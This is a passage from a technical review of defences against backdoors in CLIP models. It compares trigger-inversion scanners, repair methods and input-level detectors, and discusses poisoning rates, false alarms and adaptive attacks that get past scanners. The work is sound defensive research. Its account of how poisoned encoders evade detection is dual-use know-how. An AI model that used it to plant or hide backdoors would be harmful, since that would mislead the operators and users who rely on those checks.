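| Word | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Solid patch | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Optimised patch | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Patch and word together | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Searching for one half of a two-part trigger does little better than guessing, because neither half activates the backdoor by itself. Shen and colleagues' method, which searches only for words, scored 0.48 on the two-part triggers.

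TIJO recovered the exact trigger word in 95% of cases when the backdoor needed only a word, and in 75.6% when it also needed a patch. Several misses were close, such as "ladders" for "ladder" and "horrifying" for "terrifying", while others were unrelated, such as "nasa" for "stool". A near-synonym is good evidence of a backdoor, but an operator who blocked only "horrifying" would still let through the attacker's queries containing "terrifying".

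TIJO recovers the image trigger less completely than the text trigger. It recovers the patch's effect on the image features, but not a patch that works. Sur and colleagues tried to turn the recovered features back into a patch. On models whose backdoor needed only a patch, the features activated the backdoor at least 91% of the time, but the rebuilt patches did so at most 6% of the time.

In CLIP, the gradient passes directly from the similarity score to the pixels, so a joint search shouldn't need this workaround. CLIP also encodes images and text separately, so a backdoor that needed both a patch and a word would have to change each encoder's output, and scanning one encoder might reveal half of the backdoor. There seem to be no published tests of either point.

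### Which encoder should a defender scan?

In their June 2026 audit, Xiang and colleagues tested the same poisoned CLIP models in several kinds of use. They also built a model with a backdoor in the text encoder and left its image encoder unchanged. Adding the trigger to a text about automobiles made it behave like a text about aeroplanes.

The table compares this model with BadEncoder, which poisons the image encoder, and ToxicTextCLIP, which poisons training captions. Reranking means reordering a fixed list of results, and its row gives the change in how often the target comes first. A dash means the test didn't apply, for instance because the trigger couldn't enter the system.

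| Use of the model | BadEncoder | Poisoned text encoder | ToxicTextCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification of triggered images | 99.98% | – | 9.71% |
| Classification with the trigger in a class text | – | 99.1% | – |
| Search for the target with a triggered query | – | 100% | – |
| General image–text retrieval | 0.01% | – | 0.09% |
| Reranking with a triggered query | – | +96.5 points | −2.5 points |
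| Classifier trained on image embeddings | 99.96% | – | – |

A dash applies to only one use of the model, and the same file may be dangerous in another. When Xiang and colleagues used only the image side of the model with the poisoned text encoder, the attack succeeded 0.17% of the time. But when CLIP chose among pictures from a clean image generator, text containing the trigger made it pick the target 75.2 percentage points more often.

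ToxicTextCLIP shows that poisoning the captions doesn't necessarily give an attacker control of the text encoder. The poisoned captions had some effect in the attack's own test, where the target reached the top five results in 7.5% of cases. Stronger settings raised this to 21.5%, but triggered queries still didn't promote the target in ordinary search. A defender who knows that an attacker tampered with captions therefore still doesn't know which encoder to scan.

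All of these tests used the same CLIP architecture, and most used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so the exact rates may differ on other systems. But the basic pattern follows from how CLIP works, since a trigger can act only through an encoder that receives it.

The choice of scan should therefore depend on which inputs outsiders can control. A service that classifies uploaded photographs with its own fixed texts needs a scan for image triggers, while one that lets users search its own photographs with text queries needs a scan of the text encoder. Publishers of general-use checkpoints have to do both scans because they don't know in advance how the models will be used. DECREE, InverTune and CLIP-Inspector search only for image triggers, so a clean result from any of them doesn't show whether a model has a trigger word.

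AMDET could fill this gap, but it might miss the text backdoor in the audit. AMDET searches for a trigger that works in any text, and its first test requires an effect in 99% of texts. Xiang and colleagues trained their backdoor to affect texts about one class but not unrelated texts. A defender could run AMDET separately on texts about cars, animals, food and so on, much as K-Arm looks for triggers that work on only one class of images. At five to six minutes per scan, a hundred subjects would take about nine hours, and AMDET could still miss the backdoor if the right subject wasn't among them.

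## What does a positive scan prove, and what does a negative one rule out?

Every scanner described so far searches for a pattern with a strong effect, and the result is positive if the search finds one and negative if it doesn't. Neither result directly shows whether an attacker planted a backdoor, because gradient descent can find patterns that fool a clean model and can miss a trigger that exists.

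### Telling a trigger from adversarial noise

Image models have weaknesses that no attacker put there, and universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) exploit them. Searching for a trigger is nearly the same computation as searching for a UAP. CLIP-Inspector's noise fits the definition of a targeted UAP because it is one faint pattern that sends most images to a chosen class. In a clean model, the search can find only accidental weaknesses, whereas an attacker has trained a poisoned model to respond to some small pattern. A defender therefore needs to know how strong a pattern the same search would find in a clean model.

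Three searches on targets with no known backdoor give some idea. The last column below gives the ASR that a pattern with no effect would reach if predictions were spread evenly over the classes.

| Search | Target | ASR of recovered pattern | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| InverTune (Sun and colleagues) | wool | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| InverTune (Sun and colleagues) | desktop computer | 0.17% | 0.1% |
| Adapted Neural Cleanse (Huang and colleagues) | great white shark, two runs | 45.37% and 13.09% | 0.1% |
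| CLIP-Inspector | best class on clean Caltech101 | 33.9% | about 2% |

InverTune's patterns for the clean CLIP had essentially no effect. Sun and colleagues had aimed them at the classes that UAPs favoured in different runs, so these should have been among the easier classes to reach. The search probably failed because it penalises large or visible triggers. If no small, faint trigger reaches the target class, the search can lower its total loss by shrinking the mask until the images are almost unchanged. On the six poisoned models, the same search reached ASRs of 76% to 91%, so almost any threshold would separate them from the clean one.

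The other searches separate clean from poisoned models less clearly. A recovered trigger with an ASR of 40% would be strong evidence of a backdoor if InverTune had found it, but weak evidence if Huang and colleagues' search had.

InverTune's identification step also behaved differently on the clean model. The class that gained most from the UAP changed between runs, with "wool" leading in one and "desktop computer" in another. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has no consistent bias towards one target. They don't report how many runs they made or how far the leading class rose. The size of the rise matters because the BadEncoder model's target rose by only 4.20 points, and a clean model's leading class might well rise by more. Until someone publishes those numbers, agreement between runs is a better signal than the size of the rise.

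InverTune has no rule for deciding from these differences whether a model is poisoned. It assumes that the model is poisoned and repairs it. Sun and colleagues only suggest that the method's behaviour on clean models could help future detectors. Repairing a clean model did little harm. Clean accuracy fell from 59.69% to 59.13% with one of the two useless patterns and to 59.02% with the other. A defender can therefore reasonably repair a model on fairly weak evidence, but would need stronger evidence to accuse its publisher.

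### The birthday cake in the training data

A model can also learn a shortcut that nobody planted. A likely example is the birthday cake that Huang and colleagues used for trigger inversion, which they noticed while ranking the images in Conceptual Captions (CC3M) by how isolated their embeddings were. Similar pictures of the cake, all with the same caption, appear 798 times, about 0.03% of the dataset. By comparison, about 230 poisoned pairs were enough in the same study to give a patch trigger an attack success rate of 100%.

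The recovered cake pattern had an ASR of 92.38% on a model that Huang and colleagues trained on CC3M. They repeated the inversion on a ResNet-50 model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation of CLIP, and got a pattern with an ASR of 98.92%. The second result matters more in practice because anyone can download that model. However, it was trained on the larger CC12M dataset, and the count of 798 is for CC3M.

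Huang and colleagues treat the much weaker shark patterns as evidence that the cake pattern is a real backdoor trigger rather than ordinary adversarial noise. But only the cake search started from a picture of its target, a full-size image of one of the cakes.

Any good CLIP model should match a picture of a birthday cake with a caption about one, so the cake pattern may have had an ASR near 100% before the search began. It would be evidence of a backdoor if the search could remove most of the picture without losing the match. Huang and colleagues show the recovered patterns but don't report how much of the image they cover. If a pattern covers a large area, the high ASR may only mean that the model recognises a cake.

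The two targets also differed in how similar the other candidate labels were. The great white shark label has to score higher than ImageNet's other shark classes. ImageNet has no class for birthday cakes, so the cake caption presumably had to be added as an extra candidate, with no similar label to outscore.

A better control would be to run the cake search, with the same starting picture, on a CLIP model whose training data didn't include these images. If that search needed a much larger pattern to reach the same ASR, the repeated images would be the likely cause.

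A planted backdoor is still a plausible explanation, since an attacker would add hundreds of similar pictures with one caption. Huang and colleagues call this backdoor unintentional, and it could easily come from a series of stock photos. But poisoned pairs could leave the same kind of shortcut in the weights, so a scan can at most show that the shortcut exists. Determining whether someone planted it would require other evidence, such as where the images came from and who had access to the checkpoint.

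Anyone who discovers the cake trigger can use it, so an operator has the same reason to remove it whatever its origin. The origin does matter when a client wants to blame a provider, or when a platform has to decide whether to ban whoever uploaded a model.

### A backdoor-like vector in OpenAI's CLIP

The second example is the vector that Wang and colleagues found by running AMDET on the text encoder of OpenAI's original CLIP. When they loaded it into an image generator, the generator produced very similar pictures whatever the rest of the text described. They call the vector a natural backdoor feature and compare it to a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP).

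This vector is further from a usable backdoor than the cake pattern is. An attacker can upload an image trigger because any pattern of pixels is a valid image. But the vector may not correspond to any token, and someone typing into a search box can only enter tokens. Wang and colleagues demonstrate the effect with the vector itself, which doesn't establish whether any sequence of words has the same effect.

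This result also doesn't show whether OpenAI's model is clean. Wang and colleagues assume it is and use it as an anchor when they scan other CLIP encoders. If they also used it as the anchor when they scanned OpenAI's model itself, the anchor term in the loss was constant and couldn't affect the search.

AMDET relies on its curvature test to identify such vectors. On CLIP models, Wang and colleagues varied the share of positive curvature values that the test requires. The clean-model rates below are calculated from the published precision, assuming equal numbers of clean and poisoned models.

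| Required share of positive values | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 58% | 1.7 |
| 70% | 100% | 45% | 2.2 |
| 80% (default) | 97.33% | 31% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 90.11% | 25% | 3.6 |

At its loosest setting, AMDET flags more than half of the clean encoders as poisoned. At its strictest, it still flags a quarter of them and misses a tenth of the poisoned ones. Smooth curvature is therefore more common around the vectors from poisoned encoders, but it doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor.

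### How much should a flag change the defender's mind?

The ratio in the last column shows how much a positive result is worth. Let D be the share of poisoned models that a scanner flags and F the share of clean models that it flags. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{D}{F}\cdot\frac{P(\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{clean})}$$

A flag multiplies the odds that a model is poisoned by D/F, where D is the fraction of poisoned models that the scan flags and F is the fraction of clean models that it flags. In AMDET's main results for CLIP with a text target, D was 91.67% and F about 13%, so a flag raised the odds about sevenfold. If half of all models are poisoned, as in the experiment, 87% of flagged models are poisoned. If only one in 100 is poisoned, that share falls to about 6.5%.

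CLIP-Inspector's observed ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate is 9.5, so if one classifier in 100 were poisoned, about 9% of the classifiers it flags would be poisoned. If its false alarm rate were 45%, the upper end of the range, the ratio would be close to 2.

A defender can judge a flagged model more accurately by combining the flag with other evidence. Even before the scan, a checkpoint from an anonymous uploader is more likely to be poisoned than one from a well-known laboratory. A second scanner also helps if its false alarms have different causes, since two similar searches may find the same accidental weakness.

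### Repair as a test of the recovered trigger

Researchers can also test a recovered pattern by training the model to ignore it. If this repair also stops the model from responding to the attacker's real trigger, the pattern and the trigger probably relied on the same parts of the network.

InverTune uses activation tuning. It stamps the recovered trigger on clean images and measures how much the average activations in each layer change. It then selects the layers whose change is more than one standard deviation above the mean for all layers. In the ResNet-50 model poisoned with BadCLIP (Liang), the last of the four stages changed by 1.38 relative to its clean activations, while the others changed by less than 0.18. In ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with twelve blocks, it selected two of the earlier blocks.

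Within the selected layers, InverTune sorts the neurons into two clusters by how strongly they react to the trigger. It tunes only the more reactive cluster, C, with the loss

$$L_{\text{tune}}=\sum_{i\in C}\big(a_i(x)-a_i(\tilde{x})\big)^2+\beta\,\Big(\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),g(t)\big)-\mathrm{sim}\big(f_0(x),g(t)\big)\Big)^2$$

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i, x̃ is the image x with the recovered trigger, t is the text for the image, and f_0 is the image encoder before the repair. The first term makes the neurons respond to a triggered image as they do to the clean one. The second keeps the scores for clean images close to their original values. The tuning takes 200 steps and about ten minutes and needs only 64 clean images.

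Without the second term (β = 0), the repair removed the backdoor but also made the model useless. The ASR of BadCLIP (Liang) fell to 0.004%, and clean accuracy fell to 0.12%. At the default β of 0.5, the ASR was 0.49% and clean accuracy was 55.25%, about 3 points below the poisoned model's. Raising β to 1 increased clean accuracy to 56.38%, but it also increased the ASR to 5.86%.

Sun and colleagues then repeated the tuning, replacing the recovered trigger with the UAP from the identification step. The table shows the ASR of the attacker's trigger before and after each repair. The second column gives the share of images that the UAP sent to the target, and the fourth gives the result of fine-tuning on clean pairs.

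| Attack | Sent to target by UAP | Before repair | Clean fine-tuning | Tuning on UAP | Tuning on recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 40% | 87.73% | 33.67% | 23.24% | 0.02% |
| Blended | 61% | 96.35% | 64.10% | 89.92% | 0.14% |
| SIG | 38% | 82.57% | 55.59% | 58.91% | 0.03% |
| WaNet | 26% | 96.18% | 58.38% | 25.74% | 0.09% |
| BadEncoder | 5% | 80.13% | 19.71% | 67.13% | 0.02% |
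| BadCLIP (Liang) | 97% | 98.36% | 86.03% | 54.33% | 0.49% |

(Another table in the same paper gives 0.28% for SIG and 1.02% for BadEncoder with the recovered trigger, which doesn't change the overall result.)

Tuning on the recovered triggers removed all six backdoors almost completely, while tuning on the universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) left all six at least partly working. For three of the attacks, tuning on the UAP did worse than fine-tuning on clean data, although the clean fine-tuning used 500,000 image–caption pairs and far more training.

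How often a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) causes images to be classified as the target class doesn't predict how useful it is for repair. On the Blended model, the UAP caused 61% of images to be classified as "mushroom", but tuning on it lowered the attack success rate by only 6 points. On the WaNet model, the UAP caused only 26% to be classified as "mushroom", but tuning on it lowered the attack success rate by 70 points. Two patterns can therefore produce the same prediction while affecting different neurons.

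This is in tension with the paper's theorem that the UAP is functionally equivalent to the trigger. The UAP for BadCLIP (Liang) has nearly the same effect as the trigger on the network's output, but not on its internal computation. A defender who judges a recovered pattern only by its ASR can't detect that difference.

Sun and colleagues also tried a stronger alternative on BadCLIP (Liang), using adversarial examples aimed at "mushroom", with a separate pattern for each image. Tuning on these left an ASR of 33.42%, compared with 54.33% for the UAP and 0.49% for the recovered trigger. They conclude that recovered triggers are distinct from adversarial examples.

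The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. The recovered trigger is the same for every image and has a mask, unlike the adversarial examples, and it also differs in the penalties used to optimize it. Any of these differences could explain the better repair. The experiment did not test a single noise pattern applied to all images without a mask and targeting "mushroom".

CLIP-Inspector's repair comes close to that comparison. Its recovered triggers have the form of adversarial noise, and fine-tuning on them lowered the average ASR from 84.37% to 6.10%, far more than fine-tuning on wrong-class triggers or random noise did. The models and fine-tuning differed from InverTune's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that a pattern can have the form of adversarial noise and also act through the backdoor. A repair with controls can help determine which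 weakness the pattern uses.

The controls matter because a repair can work without any recovered trigger. PAR, which fine-tunes the model without inverting a trigger, reduced the Blended backdoor's ASR to 0.16%, almost the same as InverTune's 0.14%. On BadCLIP (Liang), the ASR after PAR was 17.78%. A successful repair is good evidence about the recovered pattern only when the same procedure fails with a different pattern or with none.

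Sun and colleagues report that after the poisoned BadCLIP (Liang) model was repaired with the recovered trigger, the UAP made for the poisoned model no longer fooled it. This is another sign that the recovered trigger and the UAP were related, although training against the UAP left the trigger working more than half the time. But they tested only the old UAP. Computing a new one for the repaired model would show whether the repair removed the weakness or left the model vulnerable to a different UAP.

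A defender can't run the decisive part of this test, because measuring the remaining ASR requires the attacker's trigger. They can check whether the recovered pattern still works, but the tuning is designed to disable it. Scanning the repaired model again from a new starting point is more informative, since it could find another pattern that triggers the same target.

### Backdoors too weak to find

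Sun and colleagues tested how InverTune copes with weaker backdoors by lowering the poisoning rate for BadCLIP (Liang):

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs | ASR before repair | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 50 | 1.30% | target not identified |
| 0.05% | 250 | 65.53% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 88.34% | 0.36% |
| 0.3% | 1,500 | 98.36% | 0.49% |
| 1.0% | 5,000 | 98.80% | 0.81% |

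At the lowest poisoning rate, InverTune couldn't identify the target, which is partly reassuring because the backdoor hardly worked. But the detection limit could lie anywhere between an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.30% and 65.53%, so InverTune might miss a backdoor that works on a third of images, which would be a serious problem. Testing models with ASRs in this range would be more informative than testing the three higher poisoning rates, at which the backdoor was already strong.

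Even 1.30% may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 triggered images reaches the target would be

$$1-(1-0.013)^{100}\approx 73\%$$

compared with about 10% if the ASR were 0.1%, the no-effect rate for 1,000 classes. For a system that makes a single decision per person, the risk is small. For an upload filter that lets people try again, it isn't.

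A poisoning rate of 0.01% can still produce a strong backdoor. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a patch trigger reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% at that rate in a model trained from scratch. A defender therefore can't assume that if there are too few poisoned samples to notice in the training data, the backdoor will be too weak to matter or for a scanner to find.

A negative result can also mean that the search went badly. As the two shark searches show, one run can do much worse than another with the same settings. Repeating the search from several starting points reduces this risk, but it doesn't help if the search can't represent the trigger or any substitute for it, or if the target isn't among the candidates.

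By Bayes' rule, a scan that raises no flag multiplies the odds that the model is poisoned by (1 − D)/(1 − F), where D is the share of poisoned models the scan flags and F is the share of clean models it flags. With AMDET's main results for CLIP, this factor is about 0.1, which would lower a 1% probability of poisoning to about 0.1%. But D was measured on the attacks that the researchers chose to test. If the scan flags models poisoned by another attack only as often as it flags clean models, then D equals F for that attack, the factor is 1, and a negative result doesn't change the odds that the model was poisoned that way.

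### Attackers who know the method

Most tests so far have used attacks that weren't designed to defeat the scanner being tested. Sun and colleagues built two attacks with full knowledge of InverTune, and it still identified the target both times. One of the attacks limited the recovered trigger's ASR to 63.51%. After repair, that attack's own trigger had an ASR of 0.01% and the other's had 0.13%, and clean accuracy had fallen by less than a percentage point.

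The weaker of the two recovered triggers thus produced the slightly better repair. A recovered trigger can work on fewer images than the original and still help identify the neurons the backdoor depends on. But a scanner that required an attack success rate of, for example, 70% to flag a model would have classified that model as clean.

CLIP-Inspector had mixed results. Some anomaly scores were far above the threshold, but Jindal and colleagues treated at least one as invalid because the recovered trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) below 50%. This ASR requirement is meant to prevent false alarms, but it can also help an attacker.

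DECREE failed more clearly on BadCLIP (Liang), but AMDET still detected nearly all the models whose attackers had tried to suppress the signal it uses.

Except for BadCLIP (Liang), these are tests that a defence's designers ran against their own method. An attack that succeeds shows that evasion is possible, but if it fails, an attacker with more time or a different idea might still succeed.

Researchers have reported backdoors that become active only after later fine-tuning, so a scan's result applies only to the exact weights scanned.

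## Can triggered or poisoned images be spotted without recovering the trigger?

Scanning a model requires its weights and, with most methods, minutes to hours of computing. A company that uses CLIP through someone else's API doesn't have the weights and can't compute gradients. An upload filter may have to classify each image within a second, and people assembling a training set want to remove poisoned data before anyone relies on a model trained on it. These defenders can examine images instead of the model. Jindal and colleagues call this dataset-level detection for training data and input-level detection for incoming images.

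### Isolated images in the training data

Huang and colleagues found that in a CLIP model trained on poisoned data, triggered images have unusually sparse neighbourhoods in the embedding space. An ordinary photograph of a dog lies among many others of dogs, but training pulls a triggered image away from pictures with similar content and towards a region that contains only the few other triggered images.

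Local outlier detectors, a standard tool in statistics, measure this kind of isolation. Let d_k(x) be the distance from the embedding of image x to its k-th nearest neighbour, and N_k(x) the set of its k nearest neighbours. A simple version of the score is

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}$$

A score near 1 means that x is about as far from its k-th neighbour as its neighbours are from theirs. A score of 3 means that it is about three times as far. The division matters because some subjects are rare in any web dataset. An X-ray is far from most images, but so are the other X-rays near it, so its score stays moderate. A detector that used d_k(x) alone would flag all the X-rays.

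The result also depends on which images the defender searches for neighbours. Triggered images lie close to each other, so if enough of them are present, they fill each other's neighbour lists and no longer look isolated. If the poisoning rate is 0.01% and the defender compares each image with a random sample of 2,000 others, the sample will contain 0.2 poisoned images on average, so nearly all the neighbours of a triggered image will be clean and far away. Searching the whole dataset instead would include about 230 poisoned images, more than enough to fill a list of 16 neighbours. At a poisoning rate of 10%, even the small sample would contain about 200. The score is therefore better suited to low poisoning rates, which are also the easiest for an attacker on the open web to achieve.

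Huang and colleagues found that detectors of this kind pick out poisoned pairs easily, while methods for finding poisoned samples in ordinary classifiers' training data fail. Filtering CC3M took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. If the time scales linearly with the number of pairs, a billion pairs would take about four and a half days on the same hardware.

This defense also requires training two models, which the filtering time doesn't include. The embeddings have to come from a CLIP model that has learned the backdoor, because an encoder that was never trained on the trigger is unlikely to separate triggered images from the rest. The defender therefore trains one model on the suspect data, uses it to find the poisoned pairs, and then trains another on the remaining data, because deleting the pairs doesn't repair the first model.

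False alarms do little harm here. If 0.01% of 2.3 million pairs are poisoned and the defender discards the most isolated 1%, at most 230 of the 23,000 discarded pairs are poisoned. At least 99% are harmless, but losing them will barely affect the new model, except perhaps on rare subjects. The same list would be very poor evidence against the people who posted the images. As in the birthday cake example, a high score can't show whether anyone planted the pair.

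### BDetCLIP: changing the class descriptions

Once a model is in use, the operator can test each incoming image by varying the texts that CLIP compares it with. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses two sets of texts, both written by GPT-4. The helpful set describes each class in several sentences. For "goldfish", these cover colour, body shape, fins and swimming behaviour. The unhelpful set puts an irrelevant sentence after the class name, such as a remark about sunlight on a busy city street after "A photo of a goldfish."

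Let a_j be the average embedding of the helpful texts for class j, and r_j the embedding of the unhelpful one. BDetCLIP adds up the differences in similarity over all classes:

$$\Omega(x)=\sum_{j}\Big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),a_j\big)-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),r_j\big)\Big]$$

The method flags an image if Ω(x) is below a threshold. Niu and colleagues reason that a clean image has a high Ω because its content matches good descriptions better than irrelevant remarks. A trigger is usually a meaningless pattern that training has linked to a short caption, so a triggered image's match with the text changes less when irrelevant remarks replace the descriptions.

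The formula is simpler than it looks. If u is the image's embedding and all vectors have length 1, each similarity is a dot product, and the sum becomes

$$\Omega(x)=u\cdot w,\qquad w=\sum_{j}(a_j-r_j)$$

Because the vector w is the same for every image, BDetCLIP measures how far an embedding lies along one fixed direction, roughly from "class name plus irrelevant remark" to "description of an object". The operator can compute w once and then needs only one dot product per image. In the test by Niu and colleagues, 50,000 images took just over three minutes, about 4 milliseconds each.

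The formula also suggests that the detector could miss most of the triggered images together. Their embeddings are similar, so their values of Ω are similar too, and with some texts those values may fall among those of the clean images.

### How well BDetCLIP works

Niu and colleagues compared BDetCLIP with three older detectors that alter the image instead of the text. STRIP overlays other pictures on the image, SCALE-UP amplifies its pixel values, and TeCo corrupts it with noise, blur, fog and similar effects. All three then check how the prediction changes. The table gives AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. The first two rows are averages over three targets ("ant", "banana" and "basketball"), and ISSBA is an attack whose trigger differs from image to image.

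| Attack | BDetCLIP | TeCo | SCALE-UP | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.968 | 0.860 | 0.739 | 0.632 |
| Blended | 0.936 | 0.952 | 0.692 | 0.200 |
| ISSBA | 0.927 | 0.496 | 0.515 | 0.351 |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 0.694 | 0.443 | 0.669 | 0.794 |
| BadCLIP (Bai) | 0.977 | 0.428 | 0.976 | 0.987 |

BDetCLIP does well on the conventional attacks, including label-consistent versions of BadNet and Blended, with AUROCs from 0.931 to 0.993. On BadCLIP (Liang), the attack that DECREE misses, it reaches only 0.694, and STRIP does better on both BadCLIP attacks. But STRIP isn't a good general substitute. Its AUROC on Blended is 0.200, so it usually rates triggered images as cleaner than clean ones, perhaps because the pictures it overlays mask a faint trigger.

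The captions used for poisoning may explain part of BDetCLIP's trouble with BadCLIP (Liang). For the conventional attacks, Niu and colleagues gave every poisoned image the same template caption for the target, whereas Sun and colleagues used 131 different mushroom captions to reproduce BadCLIP (Liang). An image whose trigger is tied to varied text should respond to a change of text more like a real mushroom image does. Fine-tuning the poisoned model with CleanCLIP, a repair method, failed to remove the backdoor, leaving an ASR of 90.2%, but it made triggered images easier to detect, raising BDetCLIP's AUROC to 0.909.

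For BadCLIP (Bai), Niu and colleagues had to build the unhelpful texts from the classifier's learned prompts. An operator can do this only if the system accepts such prompts as input. The other tests needed only the embeddings of images and ordinary texts.

BDetCLIP does not work with an API that returns only the winning class. TeCo does, but it took about 0.8 seconds per image and ranked images worse than chance on both BadCLIP attacks.

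The wording strongly affects how well some attacks are detected. In a test with the target "ant", Niu and colleagues lengthened the irrelevant sentence from at most 10 words to at most 30. The AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.644 for Blended, but only from 0.987 to 0.980 for BadNet. They explain that long irrelevant text destroys the meaning of the prompt, so even triggered images react to it. Since the score is a projection onto w, the longer sentences must also have turned w towards a direction in which the Blended cluster overlaps with clean images.

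Using five helpful sentences per class instead of one raised the average AUROC over four attacks slightly, from 0.950 to 0.964. When Niu and colleagues replaced the irrelevant texts with plain class templates, the average dropped to 0.862. GPT-4 isn't essential, since texts written by two small open models gave AUROCs between 0.947 and 0.983. Writing both the helpful and irrelevant texts for 101 food classes with GPT-4 cost $2.50 and took about 17 minutes, and this has to be done only once per class list.

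Niu and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest Ω in a small set of clean images. If the set has n images and later clean images come from the same source, each new one has a 1/(n + 1) chance of falling below the threshold, or about 1% for n = 100. A larger set lowers the threshold, which reduces false alarms but lets more triggered images through.

AUROC doesn't show how many triggered images a filter catches at a given false alarm rate. If the scores of clean and triggered images followed normal distributions of equal width, a filter with an AUROC of 0.93 would catch only about 41% of triggered images at a false alarm rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch about 83%. The detection rate on real scores may be higher or lower, so an operator should measure it at the chosen threshold before relying on the filter.

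### Subspace Detection: testing the caption's neighbourhood

BDetCLIP uses the same texts for every image. In *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead start from the caption that the model predicts for each image. They argue that a real photograph of a mushroom lies close to "a photo of a mushroom" and to paraphrases of it, which they call deep matching. They argue that a triggered image lies close to the predicted caption but further from its paraphrases, because the backdoor links the trigger to one text rather than to its meaning. They call this shallow matching.

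Their method, Subspace Detection, turns this into a test. A Paper Notes summary of the work (2026) describes the steps in more detail than the abstract does:

1. Let the model predict a caption for the image.
2. Produce variants of the caption by paraphrasing it, translating it and changing its font (for a text encoder, this presumably means using look-alike characters).
3. Fit a low-dimensional flat surface through the embeddings of the caption and its variants, using principal component analysis.
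4. Start at the caption's embedding, move outwards past the variants, and describe the region there with a mixture of normal distributions.
5. Draw n points z_i from this region and compute the image's average distance to them:

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert f(x)-z_i\big\rVert_2$$

The defender treats an image x as triggered if D(x) exceeds a threshold set using a small collection of clean images. The method requires only embeddings, not weights or gradients.

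The fourth step must move outwards because triggered images are sometimes closer to the predicted caption than clean ones, and a region near the caption wouldn't separate the two. According to the Paper Notes summary, sampling in the opposite direction lowered the AUROC for WaNet, the warping attack, from 0.931 to 0.246, which means the triggered images were usually closer to the region than the clean ones.

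The figures below, from the same summary, are AUROCs averaged over seven attacks on a ResNet-50 CLIP: BadNet, Blended, SIG, WaNet, TrojVQA, BadCLIP and the attack of Carlini and Terzis. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

| Texts used | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase only | 0.686 | 0.651 | 0.649 |
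| Font change only | 0.600 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Translation only | 0.589 | 0.538 | 0.543 |
| Subspace Detection | 0.922 | 0.858 | 0.873 |

A single rewording is a weak test because the result depends too much on which rewording the defender picks. Combining font changes with paraphrases already gave 0.953 for BadNet and 0.913 for WaNet, so translation adds little. The method did best on the attack of Carlini and Terzis, at 0.994, and was relatively weak on SIG, which uses a striped trigger. These numbers come from a secondary source, and the averages could include a poor result on one attack. Separate results for BadCLIP would be the most interesting, since BDetCLIP performs poorly on Liang's version of that attack.

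The lower figures for renditions and drawings make sense because a pencil sketch of a mushroom also matches "a photo of a mushroom" less closely than a photograph does, so its distance is larger even without a trigger. A threshold set on photographs is therefore likely to produce more false alarms on drawings.

When Niu and colleagues classified images with GPT-4's descriptions instead of the template, most of their triggers still had an ASR between 75% and 96%. This can be compatible with shallow matching, because classification requires only that the image be closer to the target's description than to those of other classes. A triggered image can move away from every text about bananas and still be closer to them than to any text about ants. Subspace Detection measures the distance itself, so it can detect a change that doesn't alter the prediction.

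Niu and colleagues report an extreme case of shallow matching. A label-consistent BadNet trigger for "banana" worked on 97.4% of images with the template but on only 0.4% with the descriptions. It is unclear why this trigger almost stopped working when similar triggers for "ant" and "basketball" didn't.

The signal should be weaker if the attacker's captions cover many wordings, because the trigger is tied to captions with similar meanings as well as to one specific caption. The Paper Notes summary also lists attacks designed to match semantic variants as a limitation.

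### CLIPGUARD: repainting the suspicious region

Rejecting an image may be too drastic for some services. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces CLIPGUARD, which tries to remove the trigger and let the rest of the image through. It needs only embeddings and the similarities computed from them, not the model's parameters or logits (the raw class scores).

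It starts by dividing the image into a grid, for example of 8 × 8 cells. It masks one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. Where the movement is large, SAM (Segment Anything), a model that outlines objects, divides the area into segments. CLIPGUARD then paints over each segment to match its surroundings, giving a new image x̂_s for segment s, and computes

$$\text{score}(s)=\alpha\,\lVert f(\hat{x}_s)-f(x)\rVert_2+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{t\in T}\Big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),g(t)\big)-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(\hat{x}_s),g(t)\big)\Big]$$

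where T contains the k texts that best match the original image, and α and β are weights. A segment scores high if removing it moves the embedding a long way and makes the image match its predicted texts less well. The final image has the high-scoring segments painted over, by a diffusion model if the resolution is high and by simple interpolation if it is low. CLIPGUARD also stores the embeddings of the segments it removes, so it can recognise a recurring trigger faster.

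In the all-to-one setting, where every triggered image should go to the same target, the average ASR across a visible patch, a blended overlay and a physical object fell from 97.46% to 4.87% on an ImageNet subset. On BadCLIP (Liang), the ASR fell from 98.80% to 2.13%, so the patch is easy to handle for a method that can cover it up, although it is difficult for DECREE and BDetCLIP. With an 8 × 8 grid, one image took 0.95 seconds on an RTX 4090. A 4 × 4 grid took 0.54 seconds but left an ASR of 10.87% in that test.

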